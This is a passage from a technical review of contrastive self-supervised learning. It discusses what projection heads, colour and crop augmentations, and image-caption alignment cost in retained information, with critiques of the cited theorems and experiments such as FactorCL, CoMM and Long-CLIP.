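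Ouyang and colleagues also report that their estimated bounds correlate with accuracy across different heads. The correlations for the lower bound are 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.81 on CIFAR-10, and for a matching upper bound they are 0.79 and 0.68. But the estimates replace mutual information with a quantity computed from tables of similarities between items, and I(h;R) with the contrastive loss on h. They may be useful for ranking heads, but they don't support the theorem because they don't measure its terms. The heads also differed in accuracy by only a few points.

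### Has h become partly invariant too?

The boundary between backbone and head is only where researchers choose to cut the network. If the last layers adapt most to the training task, the layers just before them should adapt somewhat as well. Bordes and colleagues tested this by training SimCLR on computer-generated scenes, each showing an object under a coloured spotlight, and probing every layer for the factors used to generate them. All the factors were easier to read before the head than after it. The object's rotation was easiest to read from h, but the spotlight's colour was easiest to read one block of layers earlier, so some of the colour information had already become less accessible in h.

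This also happens outside contrastive learning. Bordes and colleagues trained a second network, with labels, to predict the object's rotation. Its last layer was best for predicting rotation, but layers three to five earlier were best for predicting the spotlight's position. They found a similar pattern in a ResNet-50 with a head on top, trained on the labels of 250 ImageNet classes. The last layer of the head worked best for new photographs of those classes, and the backbone worked best for the classes left out of training.

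Rusak and colleagues found that linear classifiers did little better than guessing at detecting augmentations from h, the output of SimCLR's encoder, on CIFAR-10. But a linear classifier can miss information that a nonlinear one can use, and Chen and colleagues' small networks detected noise and edge filtering from h almost perfectly. Together, these results suggest that h is partly invariant to augmentations as far as a linear classifier can tell, but still holds much of the information about them.

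The best layer to keep also depends on the training pairs. Bordes and colleagues found that when the positive pairs match the later task, the best layer is closer to the end of the network and the head is less necessary. The best layer of a SimCLR encoder also varied across several ordinary classification datasets.

Large models trained on captions show the effect as well. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a contrastive model trained on 5.4 billion pairs of images and captions, whose largest vision network has 50 layers. The model's final output is very good at the matching it was trained for. It classifies 85.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly by comparing them with the class names, without any labelled training images. But the best general-purpose representations came from intermediate layers. Finding the best layer for a task takes labelled examples of that task, so a user who doesn't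 yet know the task can't tell which layer to use.

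## What do image augmentations cost on real tasks?

Random recolouring makes SimCLR better at recognising objects, but it seems to make the learned representation less useful for telling similar birds apart by their plumage. The backbone representation h is only partly invariant to colour, so we can't determine from theory how large this harm is. Experiments clearly show the benefit of recolouring, but the harm is harder to isolate. In several experiments that seem to show it, something else explains at least part of the drop in performance.

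### Why recolouring helps object recognition

Recolouring stops the encoder from matching two crops of a photograph by their similar colours. Chen and colleagues found that a histogram of a crop's pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent as they strengthened the colour changes, for a linear probe on SimCLR and for a network trained on the labels.

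| Training | Strength 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 59.6 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 64.5 |
| Supervised | 77.0 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 75.4 |

The supervised network doesn't have to match crops, so recolouring has no histogram shortcut to remove and only makes the inputs harder to classify. The resulting drop in accuracy is mostly due to short training. The networks in the table trained for 90 epochs. After 500 epochs, a supervised network scored 76.5% with recolouring and 76.2% with cropping alone.

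Recolouring does little without cropping. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) quotes SimCLR's probe accuracy as 56.3% with both and 18.8% with recolouring alone. The paper proposes an explanation based on pixel distances. Small crops from two photographs of dogs may contain nothing but fur, so recolouring can make them nearly identical. In the paper's model, it halves the smallest distance between such crops. Whole photographs differ in too many other ways for recolouring to bring them close. Recolouring therefore seems to help in a second way, by strengthening the links between items of the same class, which HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee relies on.

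### How much should the two views share?

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, argue that the best views share exactly the information that the later task needs. If the views share less, the encoder misses part of the label information. If they share more, the representation contains surplus detail, and a classifier may need more labelled examples to learn to ignore it. In the coloured-shapes example, the best amount depends on the label:

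| What the views share | Bits shared | Shape label (2 bits) | Shape-and-colour label (3 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round or angular | 1 | Too little | Too little |
| Shape | 2 | Just enough | Too little |
| Shape and colour | 3 | Too much | Just enough |

Their formal version assumes that training produces minimal sufficient representations, which is doubtful for h. It also assumes that views can share exactly as much information as the image holds about the label, which isn't always possible. If the image is the earlier coin toss and the label is its unreliable report, a view must keep the whole toss to keep all the label information, so two such views share more information than the image holds about the label.

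Tian and colleagues tested the idea by changing the views and estimating the shared information from the InfoNCE loss. They cut two patches of 64 × 64 pixels from a high-resolution photograph and increased the offset between them from 64 pixels to 384. The estimate fell steadily, while accuracy on two object datasets rose until the offset reached 128 pixels and then fell. On ImageNet, accuracy also peaked at an intermediate strength of recolouring and of cropping. When they instead put one colour channel in one view and the remaining two in the other, and tried different colour systems, accuracy only rose as the estimate fell, which suggests that none of the standard colour systems made the views share too little information.

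Another experiment shows that accuracy depends on which information the views share, not only on how much. One view was a blurred image and the other was the fine detail the blur removed. The estimate of shared information was highest at a blur width of 0.7 and fell when the blur was made wider or narrower. Widening the blur raised accuracy until the width reached 1.0, while narrowing it lowered accuracy.

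To test this directly, they made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. The first view was ten frames of a video, and the second was a single image that shared only chosen features with a later frame. They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen encoder for three tasks.

| Features the views share | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
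| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |
| Network trained on the labels | 3.4 | 45.3 | 0.93 |

With ten digits and ten kinds of background, guessing gives an error of about 90%. The encoder did best on each task when the views shared the feature that task needed. But when the views shared all three features, the encoder learned the background and almost nothing about the digit. Sharing too much can therefore suppress a feature the task needs, as well as add surplus detail.

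Finding the best point also seems to require labels. Tian and colleagues trained a network to recolour images so that the views shared as little information as possible. For images in a colour system that separates brightness from colour, this lowered accuracy on STL-10 from 86.6% to 84.3%, because the network usually removed too much shared information. When they also used 5,000 labels to keep the views informative about the classes, accuracy was 87.0%. For images in red, green and blue, the version with labels raised accuracy from 81.5% to 86.0%.

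### Birds, cars and flowers

SimCLR's augmentations suit ImageNet, so any harm they do should show up on datasets where colour or fine detail separates the classes. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen SimCLR and supervised encoders, both pretrained on ImageNet. The figures are percent accuracies for a standard network and one four times as wide.

| Dataset | SimCLR, standard | Supervised, standard | SimCLR, wide | Supervised, wide |
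|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 37.4 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 56.4 |
| Car models | 50.3 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 68.8 |
| Aircraft models | 50.3 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 63.8 |
| Pet breeds | 83.6 | 91.5 | 89.2 | 92.3 |
| Flower species | 91.2 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 94.2 |

On birds, SimCLR trails the supervised encoder by 16 points with the standard network and by 8 with the wide network. Recolouring can't be the whole reason, because Chen and colleagues trained the supervised encoders with the same crops, strong colour changes and blur. The supervised encoders also learned from ImageNet's labels, which include dozens of bird species. Widening the networks halved the gap without any change to the augmentations. On flowers, where one would expect colour to matter, the wide SimCLR encoder was slightly ahead.

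Fine-tuning closes most of the gaps, but for birds, as for cars, this is weak evidence of what the frozen representation contained. On birds, the wide SimCLR encoder reaches 78.2% and the supervised one 77.8%, but a network trained from random weights reaches 77.0%. Fine-tuning also used only crops and flips, without recolouring, so the network could learn the colours from scratch.

The gap is larger when the classes are very fine. Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, trained SimCLR on a million images from each of four datasets and compared a linear probe with a network trained directly on the labels. The scores are accuracies in percent, except for the satellite images, where they are mean average precision.

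| Dataset | Classes | SimCLR | Supervised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and animal species (iNat21) | 10,000 | 49.3 | 79.1 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 64.4 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Places | 365 | 50.1 | 53.9 | 3.8 |
| Satellite images | 16 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 5.7 |

The supervised network trained on all 2.7 million species photographs, but more data would probably not have helped SimCLR much, since going from 500,000 images to a million added only 1.6 points. BYOL, the method without negatives, still trailed the supervised network by about 25 points. Cole and colleagues also scored the same species predictions at coarser levels. SimCLR did about as well as the supervised network at the level of kingdoms, such as plants and animals, but fell further behind as the categories narrowed. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring itself, because both networks score highly when there are only a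 few broad categories, which leaves little room for a gap.

Recolouring is one possible cause, since colour helps to identify many species. Cole and colleagues doubt that it explains everything, because SimCLR shows a similar though smaller decline on ImageNet's finest categories, and researchers chose the augmentations for ImageNet. But augmentations that raise average accuracy on ImageNet could still hurt accuracy on its dog breeds. Cole and colleagues suggest instead that subtle features rarely help an encoder tell two random images apart, so training does little to make the encoder learn them. If so, changing the augmentations would not be enough to close the gap. They did not train an encoder without recolouring, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

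### Training with and without recolouring

*Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) compares three encoders trained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that stores a queue of negatives. The first was trained with only crops and flips, the second with only colour changes, greyscale and blur, and the third with all of these.

They measured invariance as the cosine similarity between an image's representations before and after a change. For a hue shift, the similarity was 0.42 when the encoder was trained with crops and flips alone, 0.99 with colour changes and blur alone, and 0.93 with all of these augmentations. An untrained network scored 0.60, so training with only crops and flips made the encoder more sensitive to hue than it was before training. The pattern reversed for rotation, where the similarity was 0.70 with crops and flips and 0.09 with colour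 changes and blur.

The next table gives the results of linear models on the frozen encoders. The first three tasks are classification, scored by accuracy. In the others, the model predicts the positions of points on a face or body and is scored by R².

| Task | Untrained | Crops and flips | Colour and blur | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
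| Flowers | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Face points (300W) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Face points (CelebA) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Body pose | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Ericsson and Gouk conclude that different tasks need opposite invariances. The table supports this for cropping. Adding crops and flips to the colour changes lowered the score on one face-point dataset from 0.68 to 0.47, as one would expect, since a crop or flip moves every point on the face. The score fell only slightly on the other face dataset, and it improved on body pose.

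Adding colour changes and blur to crops and flips, by contrast, raised the score on every task, including flowers, where it went from 0.74 to 0.83. The benefit of removing the histogram shortcut outweighed any loss of colour information. The encoder trained on colour changes and blur alone did no better on flowers than an untrained network, but that result doesn't isolate the harm from recolouring either. Without crops, both views have the same layout, so the encoder could match them by layout without learning much about what a flower looks like.

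A more direct test used computer-generated scenes, in which the true colours are known. A nonlinear model predicted the object's colour with an R² of 0.93 from the encoder trained on crops and flips, and 0.56 from the one trained on colour changes and blur. The scores were 0.91 and 0.22 for the spotlight's colour, and 1.00 and 0.88 for the background's. Recolouring removes usable colour information, but far from all of it, even in an encoder trained on little else. Ericsson and Gouk also found that joining the representations of several encoders recovers most of what each one loses.

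### Damaging a label can help other labels

The flower result fits the argument in *Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2023) that augmentations help by damaging an easy feature some of the time, so that the encoder can't rely on it and has to learn others as well. On this account, invariance isn't the main purpose of augmentation. The paper points out that researchers who wanted an encoder to ignore colour could convert every image to greyscale, but they don't because colour is useful. An encoder completely invariant to changes of brightness would have to represent every photograph the same way, since repeated darkening turns any photograph black.

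Erasing the random bits only occasionally can be enough to make learning the picture worthwhile. With 1,024 candidates, an encoder that reads 15 shared bits has a loss of 0.02 nats, so learning the picture can lower the loss by at most 0.02. If an augmentation erases the bits from the anchor in a fifth of comparisons, the loss in those comparisons is 6.93, and the average rises to 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 6.93, or 1.40 nats. The possible gain from learning the picture is then about 70 times larger, though reading the bits still lowers the loss in the other four fifths of comparisons.

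Tamkin and colleagues laid a shape, a digit or a letter over CIFAR-10 photographs and trained SimCLR on the result. When they removed the symbol from some of the views, the encoder got better at recognising the photographed object, and at moderate rates of removal it still learned the symbol well.

They also tried learned augmentations from a viewmaker, a network trained to make small changes to an image that make matching as hard as possible for the encoder. It learned to draw extra strokes over the digits and letter-like marks over the letters, which often made them unreadable. The figures are linear-probe accuracies in percent.

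| Training images | Object, SimCLR's augmentations | Object, viewmaker | Symbol, SimCLR's augmentations | Symbol, viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 86.2 | 84.5 | – | – |
| With shapes | 76.0 | 79.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With digits | 58.8 | 69.3 | 86.7 | 94.3 |
| With letters | 74.8 | 71.9 | 94.1 | 96.9 |

When digits were overlaid on the photographs, the viewmaker gave better accuracy than standard image augmentations on both the photographs and the digits, even though it had been drawing over the digits. It was slightly worse on plain photographs, so its augmentations aren't better in general. Letters are a partial exception, since object recognition fell by three points. On recordings of spoken digits over background noise, the viewmaker reached 71.3% accuracy on the digits, against 64.6% for the better of two standard sets of audio augmentations.

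On photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes, such as blond hair or lipstick, the viewmaker raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.334 to 0.509. This is the most realistic of the tests but also the hardest to interpret, because the two sets of augmentations differ in many ways and the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from damaging features.

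Tamkin and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a linear encoder with one set of weights per feature. Adding noise to a feature that the encoder has partly learned makes the two views agree less about it. On average, the next step of gradient descent then brings the weights for each of the other features closer to the right direction than it would without the noise. The theorem requires small weights and covers only features that the encoder has not yet learned well. It also compares only single steps, so the evidence for whole training runs comes from simulations.

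This changes what it means for an augmentation to preserve a label. By Tian and colleagues' criterion, a view that hides the digit is bad for reading digits. If training has to serve several tasks at once, occasionally hiding the digit does little harm to the digit task and may even help it, but hiding it in every view would remove the digit information altogether.

### Microscopes, tissue and weather

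Augmentations designed for everyday photos are less suited to scientific images, where the differences that matter are often small. *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) trained MoCo-v2 on microscope images of single cells treated with different chemical compounds. The choice of augmentations mattered much more than it did on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100. Random cropping damaged the representation, probably because a crop can cut off informative features at the edge of the cell.

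Changing brightness and colour has worked better in this field than one might expect. A review of cell imaging, *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025), says that augmentations for natural images need adapting, but reports that random intensity shifts gave SimCLR the largest benefit. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Learning on Diverse Pathology Datasets* (2022) tested augmentations on stained tissue with Barlow Twins, which penalises correlations between coordinates, and found random greyscale surprisingly effective, even though pathologists don't work with grey slides. Staining varies between laboratories, so colour may be partly a nuisance here, and the histogram shortcut exists in tissue as well. For electron microscopy, *Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging* (2026) builds its augmentations from changes that are consistent with how the instrument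 measures.

Other tasks depend on recognising an image's appearance. Rain, fog and snow show up as streaks, haze and texture, and recolouring and blurring disturb much of this. In *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)*, Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one branch for content and another for appearance. On weather classification, the appearance branch reached an F1 score of 97%, compared with 90% for the content branch and 91% for MoCo-v3, a contrastive method.

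Another of their baselines makes it doubtful that invariance explains the six-point gap. I-JEPA learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image and doesn't train for invariance to recolouring, yet it scored 87%, lower than MoCo-v3. Ouattara and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden regions also favours smooth, stable features over fine texture. Leaving out an augmentation therefore does not guarantee that an encoder will learn the features the augmentation would have disturbed.

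### Larger models

Most of these experiments used about a million training images, and the trade-off may weaken at larger scales. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) trained newer methods that also match two views, and found that removing hand-made augmentations reduced performance only slightly when there was enough data and computing power. The paper attributes most of the augmentations' usual benefit to the variety they add to the training set, and a smaller part to invariance. This suggests that future methods could do without recolouring, but it doesn't show that removing it would improve results on colour-dependent tasks.

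Colour information is also hard to measure in large models. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of five models, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learned by matching images with captions. The probes had to predict an object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana. They did worse without colour in the images, but could still identify the usual colour from greyscale or wrongly coloured pictures. An encoder that recognises a banana therefore carries information about yellow whether or not it has encoded the colour in the image. Good scores on bird or flower datasets can mislead in the same way, because they may come from shape alone.

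Benchmarks can fail to show that a model has lost colour information. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. These models aren't contrastive, but some were trained on images with randomly altered colours to make them robust to lighting. On greyscale images, a model trained without the alterations failed almost every task, while one trained with them succeeded about as often as it did in colour, roughly 90% of the time in one case. The tasks rarely required the robot to choose between objects that differed only in colour, so a model could score well while ignoring it.

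## What is lost when the views are different kinds of data?

When the two views are crops of the same photograph, researchers can adjust what they share by changing the augmentations. They can't do this when the views are a photograph and its caption, or radar and optical images of the same forest. The caption's writer determines how much of the photograph it describes, and the physics of the sensors determines what the radar and optical images have in common. Much of the information in each view is also missing from the other. A caption leaves out most of what the photograph shows. In the forest, radar may help predict the height of the trees, and optical images may help predict the chlorophyll in their leaves.

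Most guarantees that label information survives assume that either view alone predicts the label about as well as both together. This assumption is hardest to defend when the views are different kinds of data (modalities). Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem covers such pairs but guarantees recovery only of the content that both views contain.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Suppose a picture shows a circle, an oval, a square or a triangle in red or blue. A sentence gives the object's shape and whether it is heavy or light. All 16 combinations of shape, color and weight are equally likely. The table shows how many bits each source provides about four possible labels.

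| Label | Picture alone | Sentence alone | Both together | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 2 | 2 | 2 | Redundant |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to the picture |
| Weight | 0 | 1 | 1 | Unique to the sentence |
| Whether exactly one of "red" and "heavy" is true | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

Information about a label is redundant if either view provides it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it appears only when someone has both. The last label is the exclusive-or of one bit from each source, the standard example of synergy. Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?*, build on a theory called partial information decomposition, which splits the total into these parts:

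I(v1,v2;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The information that two views v1 and v2 together carry about Y has four parts, so I(v1, v2; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S, where R is the redundant part, U₁ and U₂ are the unique parts, and S is the synergistic part. Each view alone provides the redundant part and its own unique part, so I(v1; Y) = R + U₁ and I(v2; Y) = R + U₂. These three equations have four unknowns, so calculating the parts also requires a definition of redundancy. Dufumier and colleagues restrict their theory to two views because the decomposition is not yet settled for more.

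Subtracting I(v2;Y) from the total gives I(v1;Y|v2) = U₁ + S. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, this quantity is the loss from a minimal sufficient representation. Because it includes the synergy S, it overstates the loss in the earlier example of two coin tosses, where neither toss alone reveals whether they match.

An encoder that matches pictures to sentences needs only the shape. If it encodes nothing else, the first label can still be predicted but the other three cannot, including the synergistic one, which depends on both colour and weight.

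### How the loss grows with unique information

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, give a formula for what a matched pair of representations keeps:

I(z1,z2;Y) = I(v1,v2;Y) − I(v1;Y|v2) − I(v2;Y|v1)

They call the two subtracted terms the unique information in each view, and their sum the uniqueness gap. They then put this into the same error bound that Wang and colleagues use:

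Bayes error ≤ 1 − exp(−(H(Y) − I(z1,z2;Y)))

Suppose the label is the full description of the object, with 16 classes and 4 bits. The representations lose the colour and the weight and keep the 2 bits of shape, so the bound is 1 − e^−1.39, or 75%. The true error is also 75%, because a classifier given only the shape must choose among four equally likely objects. The bound rises as more of the label lies outside the shared part. As before, though, a higher upper bound doesn't always mean more errors.

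The formula also fails when there is synergy. For the exclusive-or label, it gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit, but information can't be negative. The synergistic bit appears in both subtracted terms, so the formula subtracts it twice.

Like Wang and colleagues, Liang and colleagues assume that the representations hold no information about the label beyond what the other view provides. Choi and Kwak (2026), in *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*, instead try to derive this loss of information from the training objective. They model each view as a shared factor plus a factor of its own, with all the factors independent. For example, a picture and a sound of a dog share the dog, but the sound can't contain the dog's colour. The mutual information between the views is then exactly the entropy of the shared factor, so keeping the colour doesn't improve the objective. They conclude that contrastive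 training inevitably loses it.

This conclusion is too strong, because InfoNCE by itself doesn't penalise an encoder for keeping the colour. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 170 studies, describes removing view-specific information as something researchers have to add to InfoNCE. CLIP, the best-known model trained on images and captions, compares its outputs by cosine similarity. This favours dropping view-specific information, but guarantees its removal only if the two outputs are always identical.

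Experiments find different amounts of loss. Liang and colleagues generated pairs from three hidden vectors, one shared by both views and one private to each. An encoder trained only to match the views kept an estimated 12.6 bits about the shared vector and 4.5 bits about its view's private one, more than half of the 7.8 private bits kept by the best representation from their own method. Dufumier and colleagues paired computer-generated images that had the same shape but independent textures. A linear probe on an encoder trained only to match these pairs could identify the shape almost perfectly, but the encoder had lost the texture information unique to each image.

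### Training separate parts for shared and unique information

Liang and colleagues' method, FactorCL, trains four representations, one for the shared and one for the unique information in each view. For the unique part of view 1 it uses the identity

I(v1;Y|v2) = I(v1;Y) − I(v1;v2) + I(v1;v2|Y)

The right-hand side starts with all the information view 1 contains about the label. It then subtracts the information the two views share, and adds back the part of that shared information that has nothing to do with the label, because that part should not have been subtracted.

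To make this sum large, training has to raise two terms and lower one. InfoNCE can be used to raise the terms with a plus sign because it is a lower bound on mutual information. Lowering a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the mutual information falls, so the term with the minus sign needs an upper bound. Liang and colleagues compute one by taking the same trained score function's average over true pairs and subtracting its average over random pairs. With the ideal score, log r, the average over true pairs is the mutual information itself. The average over random pairs is never positive, so subtracting it gives a number at least as large. If the score is not ideal, the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

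Since no labels are available, an augmented copy of each view stands in for the label Y. This is valid only if a view and its copy share exactly the label-relevant information, which nobody can check in advance. Liang and colleagues also avoid augmentations that alter what the other view refers to. When a caption says that a car is as fast as a cheetah, they flip the photograph but don't crop it, because a crop could remove the highway that suggests speed.

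FactorCL was tested on matching pictures with figurative captions, starting from a pretrained CLIP. Further training by plain matching reached 91.6% accuracy, and FactorCL reached 95.2%. A simpler method, which adds an ordinary contrastive loss between each view and its own augmented copy, also reached 95.2%. All the accuracies in this comparison are whole multiples of 1/83, which suggests a test set of 83 items. If so, FactorCL's gain over plain matching is three items.

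### Radar and optical images

Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen (2025), in *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?*, study linear encoders, for which they can solve the training problem exactly. The encoder for view 1 outputs K numbers and is trained so that they predict view 1's own targets, such as tree height. It is also trained so that a linear map can turn the same K numbers into the output of view 2's encoder, which is trained on its own targets, such as chlorophyll. A weight λ controls how much this alignment between the views counts. The best encoder for view 1 keeps the K strongest directions of a weighted sum of two terms, one from view 1's targets and one from view 2's output. If the two terms have little in common, keeping more directions from one leaves fewer of the K places for the other.

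Their theorem covers the case where view 2 predicts its own targets well but view 1's targets badly. In that case, the encoder for view 1 minimises neither its prediction loss nor the alignment loss, and its output predicts view 1's targets less well than the raw data do.

The proof shows only that the encoder can't minimise both losses at once, and alignment doesn't always make the prediction of height worse. Suppose K is 1, and view 1 determines the height exactly and explains 10% of the variation in chlorophyll, which is independent of height. If both quantities have a variance of 1, outputting the height gives a total loss of λ, because all the variation in chlorophyll remains unexplained. Outputting the chlorophyll signal gives a total loss of 1 + 0.9λ. When λ is below 10, outputting the height is better, and alignment does no harm to its prediction. When λ is above 10, the encoder drops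 the height completely.

Thoreau and colleagues then trained nonlinear encoders on pairs of computer-generated images that shared a shape. One encoder was also trained to predict the texture and the other the colour. Predictions on the training data got worse as the alignment got closer, although the difference was small when λ was small.

Thoreau and colleagues found that varying the alignment did not change accuracy on real satellite data, where the views were radar and optical image series of forests and the labels were tree species. A network trained on the optical images alone was about 20 percentage points more accurate than one trained on radar alone. They suggest that radar added little to the optical data, so the radar encoder could imitate the optical one without hurting accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't test the theorem's case, in which each view has useful information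 that the other lacks.

The paper lists several other limits. Its alignment loss is a regression, not InfoNCE, and is closer to methods that predict one view's representation from the other's. The theorem's conditions are hard to verify on real data, and the theorem doesn't quantify how much information is lost. The experiments also measured accuracy only on training data, and they trained for alignment and prediction together, whereas practitioners usually pretrain first.

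### Captions that give CLIP an easy way out

Captions of the same picture can mention different things. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph captioned both "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and car on a street". The image encoder gives the photograph one vector, which has to match the vectors of both captions. It can match both exactly only if those vectors are identical, which would leave out the colour and the street. Bleeker and colleagues ask whether training finds a representation that covers everything the captions mention, or only enough to pick out the right caption.

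To test this, they gave each picture and its captions a matching, meaningless identifier. This made the true partner easy to find, as did the random bits that Chen, Luo and Li added to single images. They then fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch on two collections with five captions per picture. They measured how well the models matched pictures and captions with and without the identifiers.

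Both models learned mainly the identifier and neglected other information that the picture and the captions shared. Pretraining did not protect CLIP, even though it had already learned to match pictures with ordinary captions. Bleeker and colleagues tried the modified loss that Robinson and colleagues had proposed against feature suppression, and separately tried adding the task of decoding the caption's content from its representation. Both remedies improved matching, but neither brought it back to the level of models trained without identifiers.

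This shows that the contrastive loss can lead a model to ignore shared information, but not how often ordinary captions contain such an easy cue. Long captions seem to contain one, because they usually begin with a sentence that summarises the picture and continue with details. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that the summary is enough to match most pairs, so the text encoder learns little from the rest.

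Putting one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of two-sentence captions made retrieval worse in CLIP and three similar models, even though this moves the informative words without changing the information. Swapping the two sentences also lowered accuracy in all four models, by 8.5 points in the worst case.

Lavoie and colleagues also tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on long captions. Swapping a caption's first and fourth sentences lowered accuracy at finding the right picture by 9.7 points, and deleting the first sentence, which summarizes the picture, lowered it by 17.1. The swap is the cleaner test of bias towards early words, because deleting the summary also removes information that would help any model. Long-CLIP's attention, which measures how much each word contributes to the final vector, peaked at the first few words and declined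 steadily after about the tenth. Lavoie and colleagues did not report this measurement for the original CLIP, so the evidence for its bias comes from the retrieval tests.

Their remedy changes only the training captions. They drop the summary sentence, sample from the remaining sentences in random order, and sometimes start the text with padding so that the informative words come later. The resulting model retrieved better with both long and short captions and was less sensitive to sentence order. This supports the explanation, because the model could use the later sentences once the summary no longer made them unnecessary.

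### Contrasting whole pairs

Better captions don't help with information that one view simply lacks. Dufumier and colleagues' method, CoMM, therefore doesn't try to match one view to the other. A separate encoder processes each view, and a small transformer then fuses the results into one vector for the pair. Training proceeds in three steps:

1. Augment the whole pair twice, for example by cropping the picture and masking words in the sentence, and fuse each augmented pair into a vector.
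2. Use InfoNCE to match the two fused vectors, with other pairs as negatives.
3. Pass each view through the network on its own, with the other one masked, and match the result to both fused vectors.

In the example of pictures and sentences, both augmented pairs can contain colour and weight, so training encourages the fused vector to keep both. The third step makes the network learn each view's own features faster. When Dufumier and colleagues trained without it, the network learned redundant, unique and synergistic information only slowly.

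The guarantee needs an assumption about augmentations. Write v for the pair and v′ for its augmented copy. Dufumier and colleagues assume that

I(v;v′) = I(v;Y)

so that the augmented pair shares as much information with the original as the label does. They acknowledge that the right augmentations depend on the task.

Equal amounts of information need not be the same information. Suppose the label is the object's weight, and the augmentation keeps the colour but randomises everything else. Both sides of the equation are then one bit, but the encoder learns the colour and nothing about the weight. *SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) adds the missing condition, I(v′;Y) = I(v;Y), which requires the augmented pair to keep all the label information. This condition alone ensures that a sufficient representation of the pair loses nothing about Y, by the argument about views that are each enough to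 predict the label. The first equation only limits what else the representation keeps.

CoMM therefore still depends on redundancy, but between two augmented copies of the whole pair instead of between the picture and the sentence. This requirement is much weaker, but it brings back the problem of choosing augmentations. When Dufumier and colleagues stopped cropping one of the two images in their generated pairs, the probe's accuracy on that image's texture fell from at least 84% to at most 26%. This would happen if the uncropped image contained a feature that was easier to match.

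### What a synergy test measures

Dufumier and colleagues tested synergy with a task that requires both images: deciding whether the texture of one and the colour of the other obey a fixed rule, such as stripes with red and dots with green. Their method, CoMM, reached 71.9% accuracy, while plain matching did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

CoMM's score should be compared with 75% rather than the 50% for guessing, because a linear classifier can reach 75% without any combined information. If the ten textures and ten colours are numbered so that partners have the same number, the classifier can answer "yes" whenever the texture's number is at least as high as the colour's. If half the test pairs obey the rule, as the 50% for guessing implies, this method is right for all of those and for half of the others. It needs only a representation that lists the texture and the colour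 separately, and no linear classifier can do better than 75% on such a list. CoMM's score therefore shows that the fused vector contains usable information about both features, but not that the network has combined them.

This also affects Dufumier and colleagues' explanation of why accuracy was exactly 50% when they replaced the transformer with a simple linear fusion. They point out that no linear function can compute an exclusive-or. But a linear function can get three of its four cases right, so this limit alone would allow accuracy of up to 75%.

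Wen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *InfMasking*, try to strengthen synergy by hiding most of each view's features before fusion. Training matches the vector fused from the remaining features to the vector fused from all of them, so the network trains on many partial combinations of the two views. Averaging over all possible masks would take too much computation, so they assume that the masked vectors follow a normal distribution and train on the resulting formula. They report that this strengthened synergy on generated images like those in Dufumier and colleagues' tests.

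Yarici and AlRegib instead try to isolate the synergistic part. Their method, SynCo, trains a linear map to predict the fused vector from the vectors of the separate views, subtracts the prediction, and applies an extra contrastive loss to the remainder. They report a gain of 5.98% over their baseline on the same kind of test.

Yarici and AlRegib's theorem states that the remainder provides at least S bits about the label beyond what the prediction provides, assuming that the linear prediction contains no synergistic information. This assumption can easily fail for Shannon information. For example, if the picture's vector contains the colour and the sentence's vector contains the weight, a linear map can copy both, and together they determine their exclusive-or exactly. The assumption is more plausible for information that a linear classifier can use, and Yarici and AlRegib test it with linear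 probes.

### Separating shared and private parts without augmentations

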